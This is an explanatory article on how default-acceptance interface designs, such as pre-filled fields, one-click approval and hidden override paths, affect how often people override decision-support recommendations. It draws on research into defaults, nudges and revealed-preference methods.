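# Default-acceptance interfaces and how often people override software recommendations

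## What an override rate counts and how an interface can change it

Decision-support software recommends an action to a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use it to suggest drug doses, and government departments use it to propose which benefit claims or immigration cases need attention. The software usually logs each response, so an organisation can cite how rarely its staff reject recommendations as evidence that they agree with them. That inference assumes that rejecting a recommendation takes about as much effort as accepting it, but on many screens it takes much more.

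A caseworker might have 1,000 recommendations to review in a month. Each case opens with the proposed decision and an "Accept" button, and one click closes it and brings up the next. To reject a proposal, she has to write a reason. Suppose the log shows ten rejections, or 1%. It would contain the same ten if she agreed with the other 990, if she disagreed with forty but thought only ten were worth explaining, or if she stopped reading in the second week. The UK Home Office has a tool with the same asymmetry. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The Home Office told the ICO, the British information regulator, that "accept" means that an immigration action is appropriate.

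An override is a user's decision to reject or change what the software recommends. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations shown, though organisations and researchers often use the term for other measures. The default is what happens if the user changes nothing. Friction is the extra time, steps or justification that one choice requires compared with the other, so a slow screen can have little friction. If the caseworker had to write a reason for accepting as well as for rejecting, her work would take far longer, but most of the friction against rejecting would disappear.

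### Four ways to make acceptance easier

A pre-filled recommendation is a form field or order that already contains the software's answer when the user opens it. For example, a prescription form opens with "500 mg, twice daily" in the dose box, and a doctor who agrees can leave it unchanged. One-click approval lets the user accept a recommendation with a single action, without having to give a reason or complete a check, as when a claims handler presses "Approve" beside a proposed payment. A hidden override path is a way to reject or change the recommendation that is hard to find or not on the first screen. A risk-scoring tool, for instance, might put "Change score" in a menu two screens away from the score.

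The last device is the opt-out structure, under which the recommended action goes ahead unless the user stops it. A benefits system might suspend a payment after five days unless an official cancels the suspension. Under opt-in, the payment would continue unless the official chose to suspend it. The two versions can have almost the same wording. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of organ donation forms, where an opt-in form has people tick a box if they want to be donors and an opt-out form has them tick it if they don't.

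Designers can combine these devices, but the devices produce different records. With one-click approval, the log shows that somebody pressed a button. With an opt-out structure, a recommendation that an official studied and endorsed looks the same in the log as one that nobody opened.

A designer can also change how much effort it takes to reject a default without changing the default itself. Jachimowicz and colleagues recount that people in Chile could at first opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement. Donation was the default throughout. Much smaller increases in effort may matter too. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with diagnostic software, an added confirmation step cut one class of override by roughly two to three percentage points under two of the simulated institutional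 policies. No real clinicians took part, so the figure illustrates the mechanism but is poor evidence of its size.

Overriding a recommendation is sometimes easier than accepting it. Some hospital systems show a drug warning beside an order and let the doctor carry on without responding, so not responding counts as an override. A high override rate on such a system is as hard to interpret as a low one on the caseworker's screen.

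### What goes into the count

Suppose that the caseworker opened only 400 of her 1,000 recommendations and let the rest through from a list, and that she disagreed with 40 of those she opened but rejected only 10. Her override rate is 1% of all recommendations, 2.5% of those she opened and 25% of those she disagreed with, which means that three in four of her disagreements never reached the log. Only the last rate bears on whether she can act on her own judgement, but an ordinary log cannot supply it because the software does not record objections she keeps to herself. An override rate of 1% over all recommendations could therefore occur with any rate of disagreement from 1% upwards.

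Even the first two denominators can differ greatly in practice. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined six months of alerts in the electronic health record of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Clinicians use this software to read patient files and enter prescriptions and orders. It generated 51.1 million alert events in the hospital setting, but 92.7% of them were passive or never appeared on a screen. About 3.7 million were interruptive, meaning that they broke into the user's work. The study divided overrides by the alerts that users saw, and the average rate was 95% for the eight alerts that produced the most overrides at a steady level. If it had divided by all 51.1 million events, the override rate for interruptive alerts would have been at most 7.3%, even if users had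 overridden every one.

An override rate also depends on whether it is counted by alert firing or by patient encounter. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* measures completion by dividing the number of encounters in which a provider completed the prompted actions by the number in which the alert fired. It tracks repeated firings separately. If a doctor postpones an alert four times during an encounter and completes it on the fifth, the override rate is 80% counted by firing and zero counted by encounter.

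Studies also differ in which events they count as overrides. Al Wahsh and colleagues count an event as overridden when the user neither accepted nor acknowledged it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 22 systematic reviews, uses a wider definition that includes dismissals, limited responses and no response at all. An alert that a clinician acknowledges but does not act on can therefore count as an override under the second definition but not the first. Ray and colleagues found that the override rate was among the most common measures in the reviews, but only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

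Users who override an alert don't always disagree with it. The alert with the largest number of overrides at the Mayo Clinic reminded staff to verify the medicines that a patient was taking before admission, and users took no action 99% of the times it fired. The clinic's expert panel attributed this to the alert firing when physicians entered the process before pharmacists had finished their part.

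The measured override rate depends on what counts as an override. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied drug warnings in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. Their earlier work used only the system's log, counted an override whenever the physician left the order unchanged after a warning, and found a rate of 61.9%. In the new study they also read the patient records, and the rate was 92.9% when they included cases where the physician withdrew the order and then entered the identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours.

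Not all of that rise comes from the definition. Park and colleagues had picked alerts that physicians often overrode, and the hospital had switched to a different supplier of drug rules in between. A comparison within the new sample avoids both problems. Of its 382 alerts, the log marked 200 as overridden and 182 as not. After the review of records, 355 counted as overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides. In these cases, physicians seemed to take the advice but then prescribed what they had originally intended. A log that records only the first click will omit these overrides wherever users can undo an acceptance later.

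Partial edits are also hard to classify, because a user can keep most of a recommendation and change the part that matters. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI-assisted home search, counts both modifying and rejecting a recommendation as overrides, as does the definition given above. But when software drafts text, almost everyone modifies something. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports how much physicians edited visit notes that software had drafted after listening to the consultation. Among the 960 notes with an editing figure, physicians left 14.9% untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. The override rate is 85% if any edit counts, about half if an override means changing more than 9% of the words, and about a quarter if the threshold is 22%. The share of words changed also doesn't show how important an edit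 is, since replacing "left" with "right" in a surgical note changes only one word.

The opposite mistake is to count a click to start from a draft as acceptance. In the hospital that *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes, clinicians chose to start from the software's draft in 58% of cases, but the share who then used more than a tenth of its text was 43%. A simple log would therefore record some drafts as accepted even though clinicians had deleted almost all of their text. An override rate for pre-filled text means little without the threshold at which an edit counts as an override, and the software must store its original suggestion for anyone to apply that threshold.

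### Why people leave a default in place

Psychologists usually offer three explanations for why people stay with a default: effort, implied endorsement and reference dependence (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011, *Partitioning Default Effects*).

Effort includes both the physical work of responding, such as filling in a form or collecting documents, and the mental work of deciding what one wants. A shorter rejection form would help the caseworker who accepts a proposed decision because she can't face writing a paragraph. It would do little for the one who never forms a view of the case because the proposed decision spares her from having to.

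Implied endorsement is the user's inference that a default was set because someone competent recommends it. For example, a junior doctor may assume that a pre-filled dose is hospital policy. The inference depends on who seems to have set the default, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults have less effect when people distrust that person or body. The inference can be sensible if a specialist chose the dose, but it can mislead if the dose is only the supplier's original setting.

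The third explanation is that people treat the default as something they already have, so it becomes their reference point and changing it feels like a loss. Dinner and colleagues connect this with query theory, in which a person facing a choice asks herself questions one after another, such as why to keep the present option and then why to switch. Her answers to the first question make it harder to recall answers to the second, so the first yields more reasons and carries more weight. A default tends to determine which question comes first. On this account, a doctor who finds 500 mg in the dose box first thinks of reasons why 500 mg is right, and then thinks of fewer reasons for 250 mg. If asked afterwards, she would truthfully say that she agreed with the dose.

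All three can produce default-dependent acceptance, in which a person accepts a recommendation but would have chosen the other option if that had been the default. Only the first involves friction, and the physical effort of responding is the part of that friction a designer can most directly add or remove.

It is hard to tell from general research on defaults how much the effort of leaving a default contributes to its effect, compared with endorsement and the sense of already having the option. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and had two trained coders rate how strongly each experiment's design involved each explanation. Default effects were larger in experiments rated higher for endorsement and for the sense of already having the option, but had no detectable relationship with the ratings for ease. They urge caution about that null result because the ratings were rough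 and the experiments seldom varied how hard it was to leave the default. Workplace software varies this difficulty a great deal, so the null result gives little reason to think that requiring a written justification for only one answer has no effect.

### Friction, automation bias and fear of blame

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, also lowers an override rate and is easy to confuse with friction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes flight crews who followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and who cross-checked less when the automation was present. A user with this bias has no objection to suppress, because she has substituted the recommendation for her own judgement. Automation bias resembles implied endorsement, but the user trusts the machine's answer itself, and may do so even when the screen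 has no default.

Fear of blame may lead users to accept recommendations they disagree with, even when rejecting one takes a single click. A caseworker who accepts a bad recommendation can point to the software, but if she rejects a good one, she alone is responsible for the error.

Automation bias reduces the number of recommendations the caseworker disagrees with, while friction and fear of blame reduce the share of her disagreements that she acts on. Ten overrides in a month could be all the objections of someone who trusts the software too much, or a quarter of the objections of someone who is tired or worried. A quicker way to reject recommendations would help the tired caseworker, while the worried one needs some assurance about what happens to people who override the software and turn out to be wrong. Neither change would do much for a caseworker who believes whatever appears on the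 screen.

Requiring a written reason can discourage overrides in two ways. Writing it takes time, which adds friction, and it leaves a signed record that a supervisor can hold against the caseworker. If an organisation removed the box and overrides went up, it would not know which of the two had been holding them down. A test that kept the caseworker's name on every rejection and removed only the typing would help separate them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists another approach, which is to require a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, so either choice would involve typing and a signed justification. A user with automation bias could still sincerely write that the software's answer looked right.

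## Why an override rate alone cannot separate agreement from friction

An override rate depends on how often users look at a case, how often they disagree once they have looked, and how often they act on the disagreement. If users only override recommendations that they have examined and disagree with, the override rate over all recommendations shown is

O = q × d × a

where q is the share of cases the user examines, d is the share of examined cases in which she disagrees with the recommendation, and a is the share of those disagreements she acts on. The caseworker who opened 400 of her 1,000 cases, disagreed with 40 and rejected 10 has q = 0.4, d = 0.1 and a = 0.25, which multiply to 1%.

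Two offices could have the same 1% override rate for different reasons. In a careful office, staff examine every case, disagree with 1% of the recommendations and reject all of those (q = 1, d = 0.01, a = 1). In a hurried office, staff examine a tenth of the cases, disagree with a fifth of the recommendations they examine and reject half of those (q = 0.1, d = 0.2, a = 0.5). Both offices log ten rejections per 1,000 recommendations, but the hurried staff also accept ten that they think are wrong. They would have disagreed with another 180 if the 900 cases they didn't examine were like the 100 they did. The 180 is an overestimate if staff choose to examine the cases that look odd.

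The override rate is the product of three shares: the share of cases users examine, the share of those in which they disagree with the software, and the share of those disagreements they act on. No share can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as the override rate. A rate of 60% means that each share is at least 60%, but a rate of 1% only means that each is at least 1%. High rates are therefore more informative than low ones, as long as overriding takes a deliberate act. The formula doesn't hold for drug warnings that count as overridden when the doctor ignores them, because the rate then includes warnings that nobody read.

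A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 4% to 1% over a year, the software may have improved, staff may have less time per case, or a new form may have made rejections slower. The interface can also change how often users disagree with the recommendation. If query theory is right, the same user would disagree more often if the form were blank than if it were pre-filled.

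An organisation can estimate some of the missing shares from other data. A record of which files users opened gives an upper limit on q, and tests with planted errors give an estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. It can also change the default and see whether decisions change with it.

### What reversing the default reveals

Suppose software recommends continuing a benefit unchanged (option A) rather than sending the claim for further review (option B). The organisation randomly assigns cases to two versions of the screen, with the same staff and software for both. Both versions display the recommendation, but one has A already selected and the other has B. If 96% of cases end with A when A is the default and 60% do when B is the default, the override rate, defined as the share of cases that end with B, is 4% on the first screen and 40% on the second.

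Suppose also that no user would choose A only when B was already selected, or B only when A was. Then the 60% who ended with A on the second screen would have chosen A on either screen, and the 4% who ended with B on the first screen would have chosen B on either. The other 36% follow the default.

| Group | Share of cases | Outcome if A is the default | Outcome if B is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
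| Choose A regardless | 60% | A | A |
| Choose B regardless | 4% | B | B |
| Follow the default | 36% | A | B |

On the first screen, 36 of every 96 acceptances, or 37.5%, are default-dependent. The log doesn't show which ones they are.

This figure changes little if a few users always pick the option that isn't selected. These users must be among the 4% who chose B on the first screen, so they make up at most 4% of all users. Between 36% and 40% of users would then follow the default, and between 37.5% and 41.7% of acceptances would be default-dependent.

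Reversing the default would distinguish the careful office from the hurried one. In the careful office, 99% of cases would end with the recommended option whichever option was the default. In the hurried office, if staff still examined a tenth of cases and acted on half of their views, only 4% would end with the recommended option once the other became the default. But an office that read every case, disagreed with a fifth of the recommendations and acted on only one in twenty of its views would produce the same results. Reversing the default can therefore reveal how much the people who look and act disagree with the recommendations, but not whether the others failed to look or failed to act.

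A default-dependent acceptance is not necessarily a suppressed disagreement. Some users are indifferent because the claim could reasonably go either way, so they accept whichever option is selected. Others treat the selected option as advice, and some never open the file. Only users who thought A was wrong, but left it because changing it was too much trouble or too risky, suppressed a disagreement. In the example, they could account for anywhere from none to 36% of the cases. Results from hospitals that have changed defaults in working health-record systems need the same caution.

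### Inferring preferences from two defaults

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck 2018; peer-reviewed version 2020) develops a method for estimating what people prefer when the default affects what they choose. The method needs only one choice from each person, under one default. The paper's running example is an internet company that asks customers for permission to use their data. Suppose 40% give permission under opt-in, where the default is refusal, and 65% do under opt-out, where the default is permission. The 40% who opted in and the 35% who opted out all chose against the default. They represent the 75% of customers who would choose the same way under either policy, whom Goldin and Reck call consistent. Among these customers, 40/75, or 53%, prefer to give permission.

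In the benefits example the same calculation gives 60/(60 + 4), so about 94% of consistent choices favour A. The method rests on four assumptions:

- Which option a person prefers does not depend on which one is the default.
- The people who face each default are comparable, as they will be if the organisation assigns defaults at random.
- A person who would choose the same option under both defaults really does prefer it.
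- Nobody moves against a default.

The first assumption allows for friction. A rejection form that takes ten minutes can change what a caseworker does without changing which outcome she thinks is right. The assumption fails if people read the default as advice, because the default then changes their view of the options. Goldin and Reck thought this unlikely in their main application, a company pension plan, because employees who were not automatically enrolled did not move their contributions to the default rate for those who were. It is much harder to rule out in decision-support software, whose purpose is to give advice. Showing the same recommendation on both screens and changing only which option is selected reduces the problem, but users may still take the selected option as a sign of what their manager wants.

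The third assumption is a bigger problem for override rates, because it fails when people make the same mistake under both defaults. A caseworker with automation bias who sees "A recommended" will choose A even when B is already selected, and the method will count her as someone who prefers A. It will also count a caseworker who favours B but chooses A for fear of being blamed for departing from the software. Reversing the default therefore reveals only the errors that depend on the default.

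If some people do reject whichever option is the default, the method counts them as consistent choosers and splits them evenly between the two options, which pulls the estimate towards one half. In the benefits example, the true share of consistent choosers who favour A would then be higher than 94%.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the method does not directly measure the preferences of people who follow the default. All or none of them might prefer A, so the share of all benefit cases in which the user prefers A could be anywhere from 60% to 96%. Narrowing that range requires a further assumption about how these people compare with the others.

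Pension data show how much estimates of default-followers' preferences depend on what is assumed about them. In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance firm changed its plan from opt-in to opt-out, and enrolment among new employees rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. Goldin and Reck calculated that 63.2% of employees were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and that 77.7% of these preferred to enrol. The same figure would apply to the employees who followed the default if their preferences were the same. But higher-paid groups were both more consistent and more in favour of enrolling, which suggests that the followers were less keen. Matching employees on pay, age, sex and race lowered the estimate for followers to 70.9%. A model in which people follow a default when they have little to gain from changing it lowered it to 56.1%.

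These estimates all use the same enrolment figures. An organisation faces the same difficulty when it extrapolates from staff who override recommendations to staff who don't. If the staff who override are mostly experienced, their rate of disagreement may be a poor guide to how often new recruits disagree. And if people only override when they care enough to make the effort, mild disagreements will be the least likely to be logged.

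Researchers can learn about people who follow the default by changing how hard it is to leave it. Goldin and Reck extend their privacy example to a second setting in which 45% give permission under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, so 95% of customers are consistent instead of 75%. A simpler form might have this effect. The additional 20% followed the default before and now choose for themselves. The share of customers who consistently give permission rises only from 40% to 45%, so just a quarter of the additional 20% prefer to give it, compared with 53% of the original consistent group. An organisation could run the same test by giving some staff a one-line rejection form and others a full page, under each default. It would have to assume that the shorter form doesn't change what people prefer or make anyone more likely to follow the default.

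A more direct check is active choice, a design with no default in which the user must pick an option to continue. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, used an online experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech that asked roughly 600 people whether they would get a Covid-19 vaccine. The share who declined was 34.2% when the default was having no appointment, 30.3% when it was keeping an existing appointment, and 33.5% under active choice. Goldin and Reck's method, with the added assumption that people who follow whichever default they are given resemble everyone else, predicted 31.5% for active choice. Benkert and colleagues' own method, which uses response times and assumes that people decide faster when they feel more strongly, predicted 33.8%.

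The miss of two percentage points changed the conclusion about people who followed the default. Goldin and Reck's method implied that more of them would prefer vaccination, whereas the active-choice result implied that about 82% would prefer to decline. But the experiment is a weak test, because the two defaults produced results only four points apart, and with about 200 people in each group the active-choice share has a standard error of more than three points. When Benkert and colleagues redrew the two default groups at random 5,000 times, holding the active-choice figure fixed, their method came closest in 56.7% of the draws and Goldin and Reck's in 22.5%.

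### When departing from a recommendation is costly

Goldin and Reck's method estimates what people prefer but doesn't explain why they keep a recommendation they disagree with. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the recommendation as a default, because a user who departs from it and turns out to be wrong faces an extra personal penalty. They suggest that an error made against advice may bring an audit or a public outcry, and that people may feel a loss more sharply when following the recommendation would have avoided it.

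The main example is a judge who decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. Let J be the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and R the harm of releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime or miss his court date. A judge who weighs only these harms releases the defendant if she thinks the risk of trouble is at most J/(J + R). With J = 1 and R = 4, she releases anyone whose risk she puts at 20% or less.

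Now suppose the software recommends jail, and the judge faces an added penalty E if she releases someone against this advice and it goes wrong. Her threshold falls to J/(J + R + E), which is 10% when E is 5. If she puts the risk at 15% after taking the recommendation into account, she thinks the defendant should go free but jails him anyway. The log records this as an acceptance. In the earlier formula, the penalty has reduced a, the share of disagreements she acts on, while d is unchanged.

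McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising the extra penalty users face for wrongly overriding a recommendation never makes them less likely to follow it and never improves decisions by the designer's own standard. The harm comes from users not acting on information the algorithm lacks, such as how a defendant answered questions in court. Decisions can even be worse with recommendations than with no software. The distortion is greatest where the right answer is hard to know, because a judge who is certain of being right doesn't worry about the penalty for an error.

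Friction probably discourages overrides more in one direction than the other. A judge who frees a dangerous defendant against advice may be heavily criticized, while one who jails a harmless defendant may never be, since nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Judges would then override cautious recommendations less often than lenient ones, even if they disagreed with both equally often. A combined override rate would hide this difference.

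A form that requires written reasons for an override fits a variant of the model in which every override carries a fixed burden, whether or not it proves right. A user may then accept a recommendation she knows is wrong. A caseworker will do so if she minds writing the explanation more than she minds the error, which is easy to imagine when the error affects a claimant she will never meet.

These results depend on the judge and the designer agreeing about how bad each kind of error is. If judges would otherwise release too many people by the designer's standard, pressure to follow the software could improve decisions. A manager who thinks her staff reject good advice too readily could defend a rejection form on these grounds. But the low override rate would still be partly due to the form, so she couldn't also cite that rate as evidence that staff agree with the software.

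McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the software could recommend jail for high risks and release for low ones, and give no recommendation in between. The judge can then infer that the risk is intermediate and rely on her own information without incurring a penalty for departing from a recommendation. They show that a suitable policy of this kind does at least as well as either the judge or the algorithm alone, provided that withholding a recommendation adds no penalty of its own. If the software shows risk scores instead, hiding the intermediate ones gives the judge less information but can still improve her decisions, because a score can act as an implied recommendation.

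Withholding recommendations also changes the override rate. If users disagree most with recommendations in borderline cases, withholding those would lower the rate among the rest, even though no user has become more willing to accept a recommendation.

### Sorting responses by what the user would otherwise have done

Their later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), drops the assumption that users lose something by departing from a recommendation. It classifies responses by what the user would decide if the software recommended yes, recommended no, or made no recommendation. A user who would make the same decision in all three situations ignores the recommendation. One who would do whatever the software recommends complies, and one who would always do the opposite defies it. The remaining type changes her decision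 whenever she receives a recommendation, whether it is yes or no.

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation can only move people towards the option it favours. This rules out the last two types, so any decision can be described by what the user would choose without a recommendation and whether she complies. An override occurs only when a user ignores the recommendation and her own choice differs from it. An acceptance can come from someone who ignored the recommendation and happened to agree, someone who complied but would have made the same choice anyway, or someone who complied and would otherwise have chosen differently. The recommendation changed the decision only in the last case.

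An organisation can use the same reasoning to divide the 36% of benefit cases that followed the default, if it adds an active-choice group of staff who see the recommendation with neither option selected. Suppose 80% of this group's cases end with A. If defaults only pull people towards the selected option, then 20 of the 36 percentage points are cases in which the user would have chosen A without a default, and 16 are cases in which the user would have chosen B. On the screen with A selected, 37.5% of acceptances are default-dependent, but in only 16 of every 96, about 17%, would the user otherwise have chosen B. Reversing the default without an active-choice group can't separate these two kinds of case. Even with the group, the organisation can't detect automation bias, because the group's members also see the recommendation.

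A person's type can change. McLaughlin and Spiess note that responses can depend on the interface, how the designer explains the algorithm and the user's experience with it. A caseworker who complies on a one-click screen might ignore the same recommendation if accepting and overriding it took equal effort.

In an online game that tested several algorithms, 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. The player knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Whether an applicant was good depended on the combination of job and personality type, except that all the engineers were good. Players without recommendations were right 69.5% of the time. One algorithm recommended the decision it would have made alone, and players who used it were right 76.2% of the time, about the same as the algorithm alone. Withholding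 its advice for two of the five personality types raised this to 78.8%. That supports the idea of strategic silence, but players may have improved because they felt less pressure to comply or because the silence gave them information, and the game can't separate these effects.

Another algorithm gave advice suited to sales and communications applicants and left players to recognise the engineers themselves. Its users made the right decision 81.6% of the time, the best result in the game, and withholding advice for the same two personality types did not improve on that. They overrode 25.6% of its recommendations, compared with 19.7% for the algorithm that recommended its own best decision. Both algorithms gave advice on every applicant, so the two override rates have the same denominator. The higher rate went with better decisions, partly because players knew to hire engineers the algorithm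 had recommended rejecting. Overriding was easy, since "Hire" and "Don't Hire" were both on the screen and neither required a reason.

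## Experiments on defaults outside decision-support software

The benefits office in which 36% of cases followed the default is a hypothetical example, but researchers have run the same comparison on organ donation, electricity tariffs and end-of-life care. Jachimowicz and colleagues gathered the studies comparing opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice that they could find by May 2017. Their 58 comparisons covered 73,675 people, 41,952 of them from a single German trial with an energy supplier.

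### How large default effects are

The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If donations had a standard deviation of $10, a d of 0.68 would mean the opt-out group gave $6.80 more on average. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, the share of people who ended up with an option was on average 27 percentage points higher when it was the default.

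For yes-or-no choices the conversion is

d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who end up with the option under opt-out and opt-in, and the angles are in radians. The same d corresponds to a smaller gap in percentage points when nearly everyone ends up with the same option. An effect of 0.68 is the gap between 67% and 33%, but it is also the gap between 99% and 82%. Suppose an office has an override rate of 1% over all recommendations and a default effect of average size. If it reversed the default, 18% of its cases would end with the other option, so about 17 of every 99 acceptances on the original screen would be default-dependent.

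The results vary too much for an office to use 17 as an estimate for its own screen. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 comparisons and no clear effect in ten. In the other two, it made people less likely to choose the preselected option. Jachimowicz and colleagues attributed about 98% of the variation to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and probably smaller ones on environmental choices, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

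The null result for effort is also imprecise. Each extra point that coders gave an experiment for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an increase of 0.32 in d. An extra point for ease was associated with a change of −0.05, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval from about −0.34 to 0.24. The data are therefore compatible with an effect of effort three quarters as large as the estimate for endorsement.

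In *New frontiers*, a trade article about default settings, Hollingworth and Barker recount a survey by the researcher Jared Spool, who found that fewer than 5% of users had changed any setting in their software. The users he interviewed said they had left the defaults alone because they assumed Microsoft had chosen them for a reason. Some of the defaults were placeholders that developers had put in while they waited for guidance.

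A default can have a large effect while leading few people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. *The Limits of Defaults* (White 2021) describes an experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default (opt-out), 42% when it was not (opt-in), and 79% when they had to choose without a default. If defaults only pull people towards the preselected option, 40 of every 82 people who agreed under opt-out would not have agreed under opt-in, but only three would have refused if they had been made to choose. Under opt-in, 37 of every 58 people who didn't agree to donate would have agreed if they had been made to choose.

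### The dispute over publication bias

Researchers and journals may be more likely to publish experiments that worked, which would inflate any average of published results. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this with a method that estimates the results of missing studies. The missing studies were estimated to have larger effects than average, and adding these estimates raised d to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advised caution because such tests can mislead when studies differ as much as these do.

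Researchers disagree more sharply about nudges in general, which change how options are presented without removing any. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effect sizes and found an average d of 0.43, along with what they considered moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe. Averaging over several statistical models of the bias reduced the estimate to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a different correction and also estimated an average effect of roughly zero.

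Mertens and colleagues divided nudges into "structure", which includes defaults, "information", such as labels, and "assistance", such as reminders. Structure nudges had the largest estimated effect after the correction.

| Type of nudge | d before correction | d after correction | d after correction, using only each study's most precise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
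| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for information and assistance, but considered the evidence for structure inconclusive. Their interval for structure runs from 0.00 to 0.43, or to 0.49 with the most precise estimates. They didn't estimate defaults separately, so these figures neither confirm nor refute the 0.68.

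Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero averages depend on the models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91% of published estimates are positive, that assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. The published results would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones, and hardly any negative results existed. The data can't distinguish the two explanations. Replication Index also calculates that the average among positive effects is still 0.26 in one corrected model and 0.44 in the other. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they mostly reflect the estimated spread of effects: the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation.

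The blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different studies, with or without a correction. In one of the pooled experiments, cafeteria customers who were served larger portions ate more, with a d of 3.08. The figure is so high largely because many customers finished their plates, so the amount eaten hardly varied within each group.

Neither 0.43 nor 0.04 predicts how a particular rejection form will affect a particular office. Stehlík (2025), in the blog post *Signal vs. Noise*, reports that researchers who synthesised 14 meta-analyses found no reliable way to tell which nudges work. An organisation has to test its own screen to find out how much its default matters.

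### Moving the refusal off the first screen

Many website consent banners hide the override path by putting an "Accept all" button on the first screen and the option to refuse behind a link to further settings. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on common banner designs with 40 participants. Removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Whether the request appeared as a banner or blocked the whole page made no difference.

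People could refuse on every version, and refusing meant the same thing, so the result is better evidence about friction than most comparisons of opt-in with opt-out. But effort may not explain the whole effect, because some people may not have realised they could refuse, and others may have taken the missing button as a sign that refusing was unusual. With only 40 participants, the exact size of the effect is also uncertain.

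Suntasia, an American telemarketing firm, charged hundreds of thousands of customers an average of $239 each for worthless subscriptions. After a federal lawsuit, researchers compared two ways of cancelling them. According to Hollingworth and Barker, 99.8% of customers let the cancellation go ahead when it was automatic, but only 36.4% cancelled when they had to act. The automatic result comes close to showing what customers would want if acting on it took no effort, so more than six in ten of those who had to act seem to have kept paying for something they would have let go. Few can have thought the subscriptions were good value, but many may never have read the letter about the cancellation, whereas a caseworker using decision-support software has the recommendation in front of her, whether or not she reads it.

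An experimenter could make the right answer still clearer by putting a wrong figure into a pre-filled tax return. Suppose a woman earned $40,000 and the form shows $36,000. If she leaves the figure alone, she may have missed the error, decided it was too much trouble to correct, or been glad of a smaller tax bill. A form that shows $44,000 removes the last motive. If people correct errors that cost them money but leave those that save them money, they are evidently reading the form, and the uncorrected errors come more from self-interest than from friction. A caseworker usually gains nothing from an error in a claimant's file, so an error she leaves in place is more likely to be one she missed or found too troublesome to correct.

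### Telling people about the default

If people keep a default only because changing it is a nuisance, many should change their minds when somebody points out the default and offers to help. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* with 132 seriously ill patients in Philadelphia, most of whom had lung cancer or another incurable lung disease. The patients were filling in real advance directives, which state what care a patient wants if she becomes unable to decide.

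The researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of three forms. The first had a cross already beside the option of relieving pain and suffering, the second had one beside extending life, and the third had nothing marked. To reject a default, a patient crossed it out and initialled a different option. Among the 94 patients in the main analysis, 77% chose comfort when it was the default, 61% when nothing was marked, and 43% when life extension was the default. By the calculation used for the benefits office, 34 of every 77 choices of comfort on the first form were default-dependent.

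With about 30 patients per form, these percentages could easily be off by ten points or more. Patients who never returned a form could also have differed from those who did. When Halpern and colleagues counted every missing form as a choice against comfort, the shares fell to 50%, 47% and 31%. The overall trend was still statistically significant, but not after they adjusted for differences between the groups.

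After each patient returned the form, an investigator telephoned to explain what a default was and how the forms differed. The investigator then read the patient's choices back and asked about any changes. Only two of 95 patients wanted to reconsider. One changed only who would make decisions for him, and the other never sent in a new form, so nobody changed a choice about care. Two months later, patients were equally satisfied whichever form they had completed.

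Changing the directive would have taken some effort, since Pennsylvania law required the signatures of two witnesses or a notary. Asking to change it over the telephone took none, yet 93 of the 95 patients did not ask. Effort is therefore a poor explanation for most of the default effect here. Halpern and colleagues concluded that many patients had no settled preference before they saw the form. Some may also have been reluctant to tell an investigator that a pre-marked option had swayed them.

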